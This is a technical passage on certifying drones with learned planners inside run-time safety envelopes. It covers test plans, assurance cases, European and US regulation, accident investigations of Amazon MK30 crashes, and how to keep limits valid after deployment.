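In this illustrative example, an inspection drone must stay within 30 metres of a power line, and a road begins 40 metres from the line. Before testing, the engineers freeze the versions of the monitor and the recovery function.

| Stage | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Survey the road edge and compare it with the drone's map | The limit is at least 9 m from the road everywhere |
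| Code | Prove that the monitor's C program matches its written conditions. Enter a negative distance, a missing value and a new fence during a mission | The proof succeeds, and the monitor rejects the invalid values and applies the new fence at its next check |
| Search | Run 10,000 guided simulations with varied wind, load, charge, position error and planner commands | No crossing while every input stays within its stated bound |
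| Failure rate | Run 3,000 random simulations in which the planner heads for the road, using scenarios that the developers have not seen | No crossing |
| Hardware | Run 300 tests on the drone's own computer. Crash the planner, freeze the position data and simulate spoofing | Full braking within 0.6 s of the drone passing the trigger point, and a spoofing alarm when map and scanner differ by 3 m |
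| Flight | Make 60 approaches to a virtual road over an empty field, on several days and at 3, 5 and 8 m/s | No crossing, and the drone stops within 2.9, 6.1 and 12.8 m of the trigger point |
| Usefulness | Carry out 60 ordinary inspections with the envelope active | Every inspection completed, with at most one needless stop per hour |

The stopping distances in the flight stage exclude the 7 metres that the margin reserves for errors in position, position holding and the map. A drone that needs 14.5 metres to stop from 8 metres per second would still stay inside the limit on most flights, but it would fail this stage because it would be using that reserve to stop. The engineers would then have to enlarge the margin, correct the simulator and repeat the search and failure-rate stages.

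If the failure-rate stage succeeds, the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous approaches in the simulator, with 95% confidence. The operator also needs to know how often dangerous approaches occur. If the drone makes 3,000 ordinary approaches without a dangerous command, which takes about 150 flight hours, the operator can conclude that the rate is below one in 1,000. At 20 approaches an hour, the two results together imply at most one crossing in 50,000 hours, with about 90% confidence. This would meet the Swiss target with far less flying than the 30,000 hours a direct test needs, provided the simulated drone brakes like the real one.

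## The assurance case and what aviation authorities ask for

If the drone passes every stage of that test plan, the operator has proofs, logs and simulation results. An aviation authority also needs to know why this evidence shows that the flight is safe enough. The operator can explain this in an assurance case, a written argument that divides one claim about safety in stated conditions into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Instead of writing such an argument, developers of aviation software usually follow a standard that prescribes their steps. Aniculaesei describes a study of aircraft braking software in which Hawkins and colleagues showed that an explicit argument can complement such a standard by making clear how the evidence supports the safety claims.

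### A case for the inspection drone

The top claim might be that, while inspecting this power line by day in wind of up to 8 metres per second, the drone leaves its permitted area less than once in 10,000 flight hours. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: a drone within 30 m of the line is not over the road | Hazard analysis, and a survey that puts the road at least 9 m beyond the limit | The road is still where the surveyors found it |
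| Margins: 19.8 m is enough room to stop | Braking calculation, and 60 flights towards a virtual road | The drone never reacts later or brakes more weakly than calculated |
| Enforcement: the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous approach in 1,000 | Proof of the monitor's code, 3,000 simulated approaches, and 300 tests on the drone's own computer | The simulated drone brakes like the real one |
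| Sensing: the position estimate is within 3 m of the truth, or the monitor detects that it isn't | Comparison with the laser scanner's distance to the line, and spoofing tests | The scanner keeps the line in range, and the map shows the line in the right place |

The case also needs to show how often the planner makes a dangerous approach. The test plan supports a rate of less than one in every 1,000 approaches to the edge, which at 20 approaches an hour means at most one dangerous approach in 50 hours. The monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous approaches, so the drone crosses its limit at most once in 50,000 hours, a fifth of the rate the top claim allows.

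To find the assumption whose failure would do the most damage, the engineer can suppose each one is false and check what protection remains. If the drone brakes at 3.6 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs an extra 0.9 metres to stop from full speed, and the margin includes a 7-metre reserve for other errors. If roadworks move the traffic 5 metres closer to the line, a drone at its limit is still at least 4 metres from the traffic.

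A false position is much worse, because the margin and the enforcement both rely on the position estimate. If a spoofer shifts the estimate while the scanner can't find the line, the drone can fly over the road while its log shows no breach. A spoofer beside the road could do this on every flight, and the figure of one crossing in 50,000 hours would no longer hold. The sensing claim therefore needs the hardest tests, including spoofing at places where trees hide the line from the scanner. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a system's reasoning can be formally correct but wrong about the physical world if, for example, a pedestrian is missing from its model of its surroundings.

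The top claim doesn't cover a sudden loss of power inside the permitted area, so the operator needs a second claim for that case, with its own evidence, such as parachute tests.

### Proofs, thresholds and test records

The agenda that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026 grew out of Shonan Seminar 235, a research meeting in Japan on testing and verifying learning-enabled physical systems. It recommends that each safety claim come with its evidence and the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid. It also warns against combining proofs, statistics, calibrated uncertainty and test records into a single confidence score, because they differ in strength and in what they support. The inspection drone shows why:

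| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that braking keeps the drone inside its area | No crossing from any recoverable state, if delay, braking and position error stay within their bounds | Whether the bounds are right |
| Calibrated error bound of 1.4 m on the distance to a wire | The bound holds with at least 90% probability on a flight like the calibration flights | Flights in other conditions, and the remaining 10% |
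| 3,000 simulated approaches without a crossing | A crossing rate below one in 1,000 in those conditions, with 95% confidence | Rarer failures, and differences between the simulator and the drone |

A test record can't replace the proof. If a fault causes a crossing in one approach in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random test approaches will produce no crossings. The proof would rule out such a fault in every state its model covers.

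The proof cannot replace the tests either. If the operator fits a heavier camera and braking drops to 3 metres per second squared, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer describes the drone. Somebody has to fly the drone with the new camera and measure its braking.

The agenda states that a threshold calibrated through testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. This is easy to forget once the threshold becomes part of a proof. Suppose an engineer proves that the drone stays 5 metres from every wire if the distance error is at most 1.4 metres. The proof is valid, but its condition is known to hold with only 90% probability, so the conclusion is also known with only 90% probability.

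A single score would hide a weak claim. Suppose an assessor rates one drone 10 out of 10 for its proof, 8 for its tests and 3 for its calibration, and another drone 7 for each. Both average 7, but the first drone could fly into a wire because its distance estimates are poor. An authority has to either approve the operation or refuse it, but it can set a minimum score for each claim and refuse approval if any claim falls short.

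### How far the envelope relieves the planner

An envelope separates what a learned component can do from what it is allowed to do. Zheng and colleagues use this distinction to argue that a system can use powerful but incompletely verified models without every safety claim depending on those models being correct.

The size of this benefit depends on how independent the monitor is. Suppose the drone is allowed to leave its area at most once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 dangerous commands. The table shows how often the planner can issue a dangerous command without exceeding that limit.

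| Share of dangerous commands whose cause also disables the monitor | Planner may issue a dangerous command |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10 hours |
| 1% | Once in 110 hours |
| 10% | Once in about 1,000 hours |
| 100% | Once in 10,000 hours |

If the monitor is fully independent of the planner, the planner can fail a thousand times as often as the drone as a whole. Most of that benefit disappears if the two share even 1% of their causes of failure.

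For crewed aircraft, engineers also assign each function a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets them lower the level if two independent functions would both have to fail before a catastrophe. One function can then be at level A and the other at C, or both can be at B, but neither may go below C. ASTM's run-time assurance standard is less strict. It allows a complex function that has not been through accepted design assurance, provided the parts that bound it reach the full level.

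Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at Xwing, an autonomous flight company, apply such a reduction in their landing example. The functions that provide the aircraft's attitude and heading are at level A, but the learned runway detector, whose output conventional systems check, is only at level C. Level C still requires a controlled development process. Durand and colleagues also note that EASA considers a failure probability necessary but not sufficient, so the applicant needs other evidence of how well the model performs.

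The reduction doesn't apply when the learned component supplies the monitor's data. If a neural network replaces the laser scanner and misses a wire, both the planner and the monitor get wrong data, as in the last row of the table. The network is then part of the envelope and needs the same assurance as the monitor. A network that misses 13% of objects, like the one in the German air-taxi tests, falls far short of that level.

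It also isn't available when there is no safe recovery. Suppose a battery fails over a town and a learned component has to choose where to land. A monitor can reject a street full of people, but it can't keep the drone in the air until a better place is found. Aniculaesei reports that Guerin and colleagues found limitations in how SORA, the European method for assessing drone operations, handles this situation. They proposed a module that selects a landing zone with the support of run-time monitoring. This should help while there is enough charge to look at several places. Once there is only enough for one, the outcome depends on the component's choice.

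### SORA's risk classes and containment

SORA, which EASA has used in version 2.5 since September 2025, determines how much evidence an operator needs. The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the population density below. The class combines with the risk of meeting other aircraft to give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). For a drone up to 1 metre across that flies at no more than 25 metres per second, where the risk of meeting other aircraft is low, the levels are:

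| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the operator controls access | 1 | II |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | II |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | II |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | III |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | IV |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | V |

Mitigations such as a parachute can lower the class. Without them, the inspection drone needs SAIL II in countryside with 30 people per square kilometre, and SAIL III if its ground risk buffer reaches a village with 300 people per square kilometre.

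The SAIL determines how strong the evidence must be for a list of safety objectives. One of these is automatic protection of the flight envelope, which is not required at SAIL I or II, with requirements becoming stricter from SAIL III upwards. SORA intends this objective to guard against the pilot's errors, not those of a learned planner. A monitor that checks every command, whatever its source, could guard against both.

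SORA sets separate requirements for containment, to protect people outside the area of the flight. The operator has to consider everyone within the distance the drone could cover in three minutes, or within 5 kilometres if that is further. The inspection drone covers 1.4 kilometres in three minutes, so the 5-kilometre distance applies. Version 2.5 requires low, medium or high containment, depending on the drone's size, its SAIL and the population nearby.

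In SORA 2.0, which the Swiss guidance still uses, the stricter form of containment also requires developers to follow a standard that the authority accepts for any software whose errors could directly take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. A drone whose planner controls the motors with nothing in between would have trouble meeting this rule, since no finished aviation standard exists for learned components. This is probably the strongest regulatory reason to build an envelope. If an independent monitor can always stop the drone inside the buffer, the applicant can argue that the planner's errors can't directly take the drone beyond it and that the rule applies to the monitor instead.

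Under the rule, the operator still has to work out what the software must do. Aniculaesei proposes a way to derive system and software requirements from SORA's approval conditions, and a development process in which the effort increases with the risk. She doesn't treat SORA's levels as equivalent to those for crewed aircraft, so a SAIL III approval would not show that the software meets level C.

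### European rules for machine learning

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them and may make decisions under human oversight, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. The inspection drone's planner is Level 3 if nobody supervises it, and probably Level 2 if a remote pilot does.

The second issue of the agency's concept paper (2024) contains guidance for Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents "learning assurance" as one of the foundations of this guidance. It covers how developers select data and train and test a model. EASA also asks for monitoring of whether a component's inputs stay within its operational design domain. If learning assurance leaves too much risk, the applicant can monitor the component's output and switch to a conventional backup, which is the same idea as Simplex.

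In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for ten weeks of consultation. It adds guidance on Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. An applicant with an unsupervised drone or a planner trained by trial and error therefore has draft guidance, but not yet a final version.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are taking longer. EASA published its first proposal for them in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

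In *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues (2026) interpret the first proposal as requiring applicants to demonstrate trustworthiness with evidence from representative operating conditions, not just verification during design. Records of when a monitor intervened, and whether it needed to, are evidence of this kind.

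### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce one for machine learning. The standard's European number is ED-324 and its American number is ARP6983. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

That date has moved before. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's target was December 2025, but in August SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told the FAA that they were aiming for June 2026. The title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products with AI to "development and assurance considerations" for systems with machine learning. A title is weak evidence of a document's contents, but this change suggests that applicants should not expect a complete procedure for approval.

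The joint standard is still a draft, so it doesn't yet require run-time monitoring or anything else. The committee plans to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train a planner therefore can't assume that the first edition will cover it.

### The FAA's rule for flights beyond visual line of sight

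In the United States, operators who want to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight have mostly needed an individual exemption. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace these exemptions. By law, the final rule was due 16 months later, on 7 December 2026. Early that month, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule had not yet been published and had been under White House review since 10 July.

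*FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists the main requirements as remote identification, the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft, operator certification, and airspace access procedures. Detect-and-avoid is a form of run-time protection, because the drone has to detect an aircraft and move out of its way in flight. It doesn't check whether a learned planner is steering sensibly near a road.

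The final rule is unlikely to prescribe a particular monitoring design. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the transport department, said the department had taken longer because it didn't want to lock itself into one technology, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that a drone meets FAA-accepted industry standards. ASTM's run-time assurance standard could become one of them if the FAA accepts it for this purpose.

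Many assurance cases assume that drones give way to crewed aircraft, as they do at present. Under the proposed Part 108, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in many places have to give way to the drone. The exceptions include aircraft using airports and heliports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. A separation limit for aircraft that don't broadcast would still be needed, even though they would be responsible for keeping clear, because the pilot of a light aircraft may not see a drone 1 metre across in time to avoid it. AVweb also mentions a report by the Government Accountability Office, which found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

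### What applicants have done

The approval that Carbonix, a Sydney maker of long-range drones, obtained from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority in 2026 shows what a SAIL III applicant has to demonstrate. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Carbonix achieves SAIL III drone certification* (2026), the company had to show the reliability of the drone's structure, propulsion, avionics and communications, and of the company's manufacturing, supply chain, maintenance procedures and operating documents. The authority then approved flights beyond visual line of sight over gas pipelines in the Surat Basin, an area about the size of Belgium.

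Carbonix believes this is a world first for its class of aircraft. The approval is a useful precedent for inspection drones because it covers the drone itself, which reduces the need to justify each operation from scratch. But nothing on that list concerns a learned component, so an applicant whose drone uses a neural network for control can follow only part of the same process.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework for controllers that learn by trial and error. Its three goals are readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. The developer has to answer 17 questions under these goals and support each answer with evidence. Two of the questions are whether the system can detect situations outside its training and whether the person overseeing it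 can see critical states.

Dearstyne and colleagues chose questions because conventional assurance cases can reinforce bias. Someone trying to support the claim "the monitor detects unfamiliar situations" will look for evidence in its favour, whereas a question can be answered "no" or "I don't know".

Three specialists each tried the framework on their own project. The abstract describes all three as drone applications, but one concerned small ground vehicles:

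| Project | Can it detect unfamiliar situations? | Can a person see the critical states? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones avoiding obstacles and each other | Yes, with the Mahalanobis distance and alerts when values pass set thresholds | Yes, on a screen that shows planned paths, separation distances and whether a drone is stuck |
| Drones planning routes to save battery | No complete answer yet | Yes, with possible paths, confidence and risks |
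| Ground vehicles | Yes, with a program that detects an adversary from the way the system moves | Not applicable, because nobody oversees them in use |

The incomplete answer is the most useful result. The specialist had assumed that some anomaly detection would already be on board, and the question revealed this assumption before anyone built a safety argument on it. The ground-vehicle answer is less convincing, because a program that detects an adversary may not detect an unfamiliar road surface.

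This was a trial of the questions, not an approval. Two of the three specialists had helped to develop the framework, and some answers describe what a system will do without giving test results. The framework has only one question on detecting risks during operation and one on automatic overrides. For the inspection drone, those two questions would have to cover nearly all of the enforcement and sensing claims.

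### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 with self-driving cars mainly in mind. It requires an assurance case for the whole product and lists topics and common mistakes that the case must address. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold in service. It doesn't prescribe a design or an acceptable accident rate, so the manufacturer has to justify both.

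AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers only the learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument. If the inspection drone relied on a network to detect wires, for example, the developers would have to show that the training images include thin wires against dark trees.

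An AMLAS argument for the wire detector can support the sensing claim in a larger case built to UL 4600. UL 4600 is more useful than AMLAS for the planner, because the envelope reduces what anyone needs to prove about the planner, and UL 4600's list of common omissions might remind the engineers to consider people walking under the line. Neither document is an aviation requirement, so an applicant who uses them still has to persuade the authority that they are relevant.

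### Whether present standards are enough

The joint committee's gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The main technical reason, according to Durand and colleagues, is that aviation's software standard requires developers to trace each requirement to lines of code, which they can't do for parameters learned from data.

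Bolck and colleagues also argue that risk assessment and certification need updating for adaptive systems. They point out that AI develops over months while aviation rules develop over years, and that flight-test rules leave little room for experiments. They help to run LINA, a Swiss test facility for autonomous systems, so they have an interest in more testing. They consider model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit model of the drone and its limits, easier to certify than reinforcement learning. An applicant who could use either method should consider this when choosing between them.

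The opposing view is that the principles are sound and need only be adapted. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are examining how to apply established safety principles to software that learns, rather than replacing existing standards. According to the article, manufacturers will probably start with narrow applications that they can verify thoroughly. Durand and colleagues partly support this view. They keep aviation's usual hazard analysis and assurance levels but replace line-by-line tracing with measured performance on separate test data.

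For a planner inside a strong envelope, the second view is more convincing. The monitor and the braking function are ordinary software that engineers can already develop and verify to existing standards. The applicant mainly has to persuade the authority that the monitor is independent and that a safe recovery always exists.

No existing standard specifies how many images of wires are enough for learned perception that feeds the monitor, or what error rate would justify relying on a network for a limit that protects people on a road. Until the joint standard and EASA's rules are final, an applicant has to negotiate these figures with the authority, and keeping the laser scanner may well be cheaper.

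## Keeping the envelope valid after deployment

An authority approves the inspection drone as the engineers tested it, with a particular planner, camera, battery and map. All of these change in service. The 30-metre area limit and its 19.8-metre margin can stay unchanged and still stop protecting the road, because the facts they were based on are no longer true. Rueß and Burton mention two causes of this problem, software updates after release and surroundings that change to include conditions nobody considered during design.

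| Change | Assumption it can break | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Fewer than one approach in 1,000 is dangerous | Necessary interventions per 1,000 approaches |
| New sensor or firmware | The position error is at most 3 m and braking starts within 0.6 s | Comparison with an independent position, and the time from trigger to full braking |
| Heavier payload | The drone brakes at 4 m/s² | Deceleration in every hard stop |
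| Worn battery | A full charge lasts as long as it did when new | Charge left after landing, compared with the prediction |
| New obstacle | The map shows everything on the route | Differences between scanner and map, and the age of the last survey |
| Different weather | Wind, light and dust are as they were in the tests | Wind estimate, and the share of images that the monitor marks as unfamiliar |

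Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose a heavier camera reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, new firmware adds 0.2 seconds of delay, and a cheaper satellite receiver raises the position error from 3 to 5 metres. At 8 metres per second, the drone would then need a margin of 26.1 metres. In the worst case, it would stop 6.3 metres beyond its limit and less than 4 metres from the road.

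### Two test drones that stopped their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, the first drone was about to land when it cut power to its six propellers at 66 metres. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 56 metres. False readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, had caused the software to register a landing.

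The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, traced the loss of power to an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its finding in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain. Neither account blames a learned component. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, so the update's role is much better established than the weather's.

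Stopping the motors is safe only on the ground, and the check that the drone had landed relied on a false height. The failure did not come from a margin that was too small. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two switches that closed when the drone touched down, and its software required two of the three sensors to agree. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors. Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches. It also said it now uses several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

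An earlier crash shows that switches alone don't solve the problem. In June 2019, a prototype passenger aircraft flying without a pilot on board fell onto a runway in Manassas, Virginia. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash explains that the aircraft could detect the ground through switches or a spike in acceleration, and that either signal was enough to idle the motors. Vibration in flight exceeded the measurements engineers had used to set the acceleration threshold, so the motors idled in the air. When any one sensor can idle the motors, each extra sensor adds another way to idle them by mistake. Engineers should require sensors to agree before the system takes an action that is dangerous at the wrong moment.

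Amazon's two drones fell at a test range while the company was testing a software upgrade, and nobody was hurt. But the company also found, in service, that dust at its Phoenix-area site could interfere with the altitude sensors. It paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April, after the FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system.

### A crane that was not there in the morning

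On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the investigators' factual report, gives the sequence for the first drone:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect a crane, which later reaches about 60 m |
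| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane on a route planned at about 61 m |

The failed assumption was that nothing tall had appeared since the last scan. Ground crews scanned twice a day, so the midday scan would have found the crane about four hours after it went up. A crew that scanned every hour could have found it before the first drone arrived. But a crane can go up in half an hour, between hourly scans, so the drone also needs a way to detect cranes while flying. The factual report gives no probable cause and doesn't explain why the drone failed to avoid the crane.

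The second collision was easier to prevent. The second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56, seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped (NTSB Reports, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, 2025). A rule that closes a route whenever a drone disappears on it would have held the second one back, whatever the cause of the first crash. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes and planned to resume them a day later, following an internal review. Two days are enough to change a scanning schedule or a launch rule, but probably not to develop and test better obstacle detection.

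A map can also be wrong from the first flight at a new site. In March 2026, a Pyka cargo drone hit a tree while landing in West Virginia. The operator's staff had measured the treetops as 14 metres above the runway, but the trees stood on lower ground. The planning software treated the figure as height above that ground, so it placed the treetops too low, according to NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026). The staff had also missed one tree about 4.6 metres taller than the rest. Larger margins might have compensated for either mistake, but comparing the map with a laser scan of the approach could have exposed both.

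Thin cables remain a problem for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery, and made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. A year later, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable at the same stage of a delivery near Detroit, lost a propeller and crashed onto a garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The FAA is investigating, and nobody has established the cause. Even so, two similar accidents are a good reason to test the climb after delivery separately from the descent.

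### Which tests to repeat

After a part is replaced, engineers can mark each claim in the assurance case whose evidence came from the old part, then repeat the tests behind those claims.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Random simulations with its own commands, flights without authority, ordinary inspections |
| New sensor or firmware that supplies the monitor | Delay and fault tests on the drone's own computer, position checks, flights towards the virtual road |
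| Heavier payload or new propellers | Braking at every test speed and flight time on one charge. If either is worse, also the margin calculation and all simulations |
| New monitor software | The whole test plan except the road survey |
| New recovery function | Its proof, simulations and flights, including starts with an obstacle in the way |
| New route or season | Survey, wind measurements and calibration of any learned distance estimate |

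The first row is short because the proof behind the envelope doesn't involve the planner. The new planner must still satisfy the assumptions behind the margin, for example that it never accelerates towards the edge.

Recovery functions need tests that combine hazards, because two hazards can arise together. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test in which Amazon placed a cart under a hovering MK30 drone and flew another drone above it. The MK30 descended to avoid the other drone and hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. It might have passed a test with only the drone above.

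Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the specifications of a system's interfaces and updating them as the model, its training data, the operating conditions and the evidence from service change. For the inspection drone, the operator could keep a list of tested combinations of planner, monitor, firmware, map, payload and limits, and the drone would take off only with a combination on the list. This would prevent a flight if, for example, a technician had fitted last year's camera to this year's software.

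### Running a new planner without authority

Before a retrained planner steers the drone, it can run alongside the old one in shadow mode. Both planners receive the same images. The old planner's commands go through the monitor to the flight controller, while the new planner's commands go only to a log and a second copy of the monitor. That copy records when it would have intervened. The new planner needs its own share of computing time, because it would otherwise slow down the monitor protecting the flight.

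Shadow mode misses errors that build up. Suppose the new planner's commands would always make the drone drift towards the road at 0.3 metres per second. Over a minute this would move the drone 18 metres, but in shadow mode the old planner keeps the drone on course, so each command from the new one looks harmless. Engineers therefore need to simulate what would have happened if the new planner had been in control at the moments when the two disagreed.

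If those simulations go well, operators can test the new planner over an empty field, then use it on one drone at a quiet site, and only then install it on the rest of the fleet. The two MK30s fell within four minutes of each other, which shows why operators shouldn't update every drone on the same day.

### When to tighten and when to loosen

One credible measurement is enough to justify tightening a limit, and the operator can look for the cause afterwards. If a hard stop shows that the inspection drone now brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the operator can immediately cut its top speed from 8 to 7.1 metres per second, which makes the existing margin sufficient again.

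Tightening a limit can have side effects, though. If the operator doubled the obstacle distance to 10 metres, the drone would have almost no room left, because its margin already keeps it within about 10 metres of the line. A new boundary that takes effect mid-flight may also immediately put the drone outside its area. Changing limits on the ground is safer, except in an emergency.

Loosening a limit requires at least as much evidence as setting it did, and the evidence must come from the current version of the drone and the worst permitted conditions. A long record without accidents isn't enough. For example, 1,000 safe hours at up to 8 metres per second don't show whether the drone is safe at 10. Raising the limit to 10 would also increase the margin to 25.5 metres, which would leave only 4.5 metres beside a line that the drone must stay 5 metres away from.

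Suppose instead that the operator measures 60 representative hard stops and finds that the weakest reached 4.4 metres per second squared. Using this figure in place of 4 would save 0.7 metres, which is too little to justify giving up a worst-case bound. From 60 stops, the operator can be 95% confident only that about 95% of future stops will reach at least 4.4.

### What an intervention record must hold

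Each intervention is a small test of the envelope, and the operator can learn from it only if the drone keeps a full record:

- the time, place and versions of the planner, monitor, firmware, map and limits
- the limit involved, the trigger threshold and the state estimate
- raw sensor data from about 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after the intervention
- the command the planner gave and the command the drone carried out
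- the recovery function, its delay, and the smallest distance left to the limit
- the wind, light, payload and battery charge
- a later judgement of whether the intervention was necessary, with the reason.

The operator also has to record flight hours and how often the drone approaches the edge of the envelope, since intervention counts are hard to interpret without them. Those counts leave out cases where the monitor should have intervened but didn't, so someone has to search ordinary flight logs for moments when the drone came closer to a limit than the monitor should have allowed. Large fleets can find rare faults quickly this way. Amazon told Mint that its drones fly nearly 6,000 packages a day. At one package per flight, a fault that occurs on one flight in 100,000 would appear about every 17 days.

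A rising intervention rate has at least three possible explanations, which call for different responses:

| Explanation | What the records would show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Worse planner | More necessary interventions in the same conditions, starting with the new version | Return to the old version |
| Harsher environment | More interventions with every version, mostly in wind, dust or low sun | Restrict flights and repeat the tests for those conditions |
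| Badly set monitor | More needless interventions, often far from any real hazard | Correct the sensor or threshold and test the monitor again |

Suppose the drone needs one intervention per hour in light wind and five in strong wind. In October it flies 80 hours in light wind and 20 in strong wind, with 180 interventions. In November it flies 40 hours in light wind and 60 in strong wind, with 340 interventions. The rate has almost doubled because more of the flying was in strong wind, although neither the planner nor the monitor has changed. An operator who compared only the monthly totals might withdraw a good planner.

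The number of interventions also varies by chance. If a drone averages nine interventions a week, it will have 15 or more in about one week in 24 even when nothing has changed. A falling rate is as suspect as a rising one, because a dirty scanner that no longer detects wires also reduces interventions. The operator can check this by regularly commanding the drone towards a virtual boundary over an empty field and confirming that the monitor stops it.

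### Envelopes that adapt in service

The faster drone can use only 32% of its 300-metre field when it keeps a fixed margin for a tailwind of 5 metres per second. If a monitor measured still air and removed that margin, the drone could use 54%.

The real gain is smaller, because the wind can rise while the drone is braking. If it can increase by 3 metres per second in the roughly five seconds a stop takes, the margin has to cover the measured wind speed plus 3 metres per second. On a calm day the drone could then use 41% of the field. This is still about a quarter more than with the fixed margin, so adjusting the margin to the measured wind is worth pursuing where space is scarce.

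Letting a system widen its own limits because nothing has gone wrong yet is dangerous. Suppose the inspection drone cuts its 19.8-metre margin by 2% after every 100 approaches without a crossing. After 2,200 approaches, or 110 flight hours, the margin is 12.7 metres, slightly less than the drone needs to react and stop from full speed even if its position is exactly right. If the planner makes one dangerous approach in 10,000, there is an 80% chance that it has made none by then. The margin has shrunk because the planner behaved well, which is no evidence that the drone can stop in a shorter distance. The first dangerous approach will probably end outside the limit.

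An adaptive envelope is easier to defend if it responds to measured physical quantities, such as wind or braking, and never to the absence of interventions. Engineers can set a minimum margin before the flight and test the drone at that margin. The monitor may then enlarge the margin at once when conditions worsen, but reduce it only after several minutes of good readings and never below the tested minimum. If the wind estimate fails, the monitor returns to the worst-case margin. The ban on a learned component changing its own limits must then also cover the wind estimate, since it now helps set those limits.
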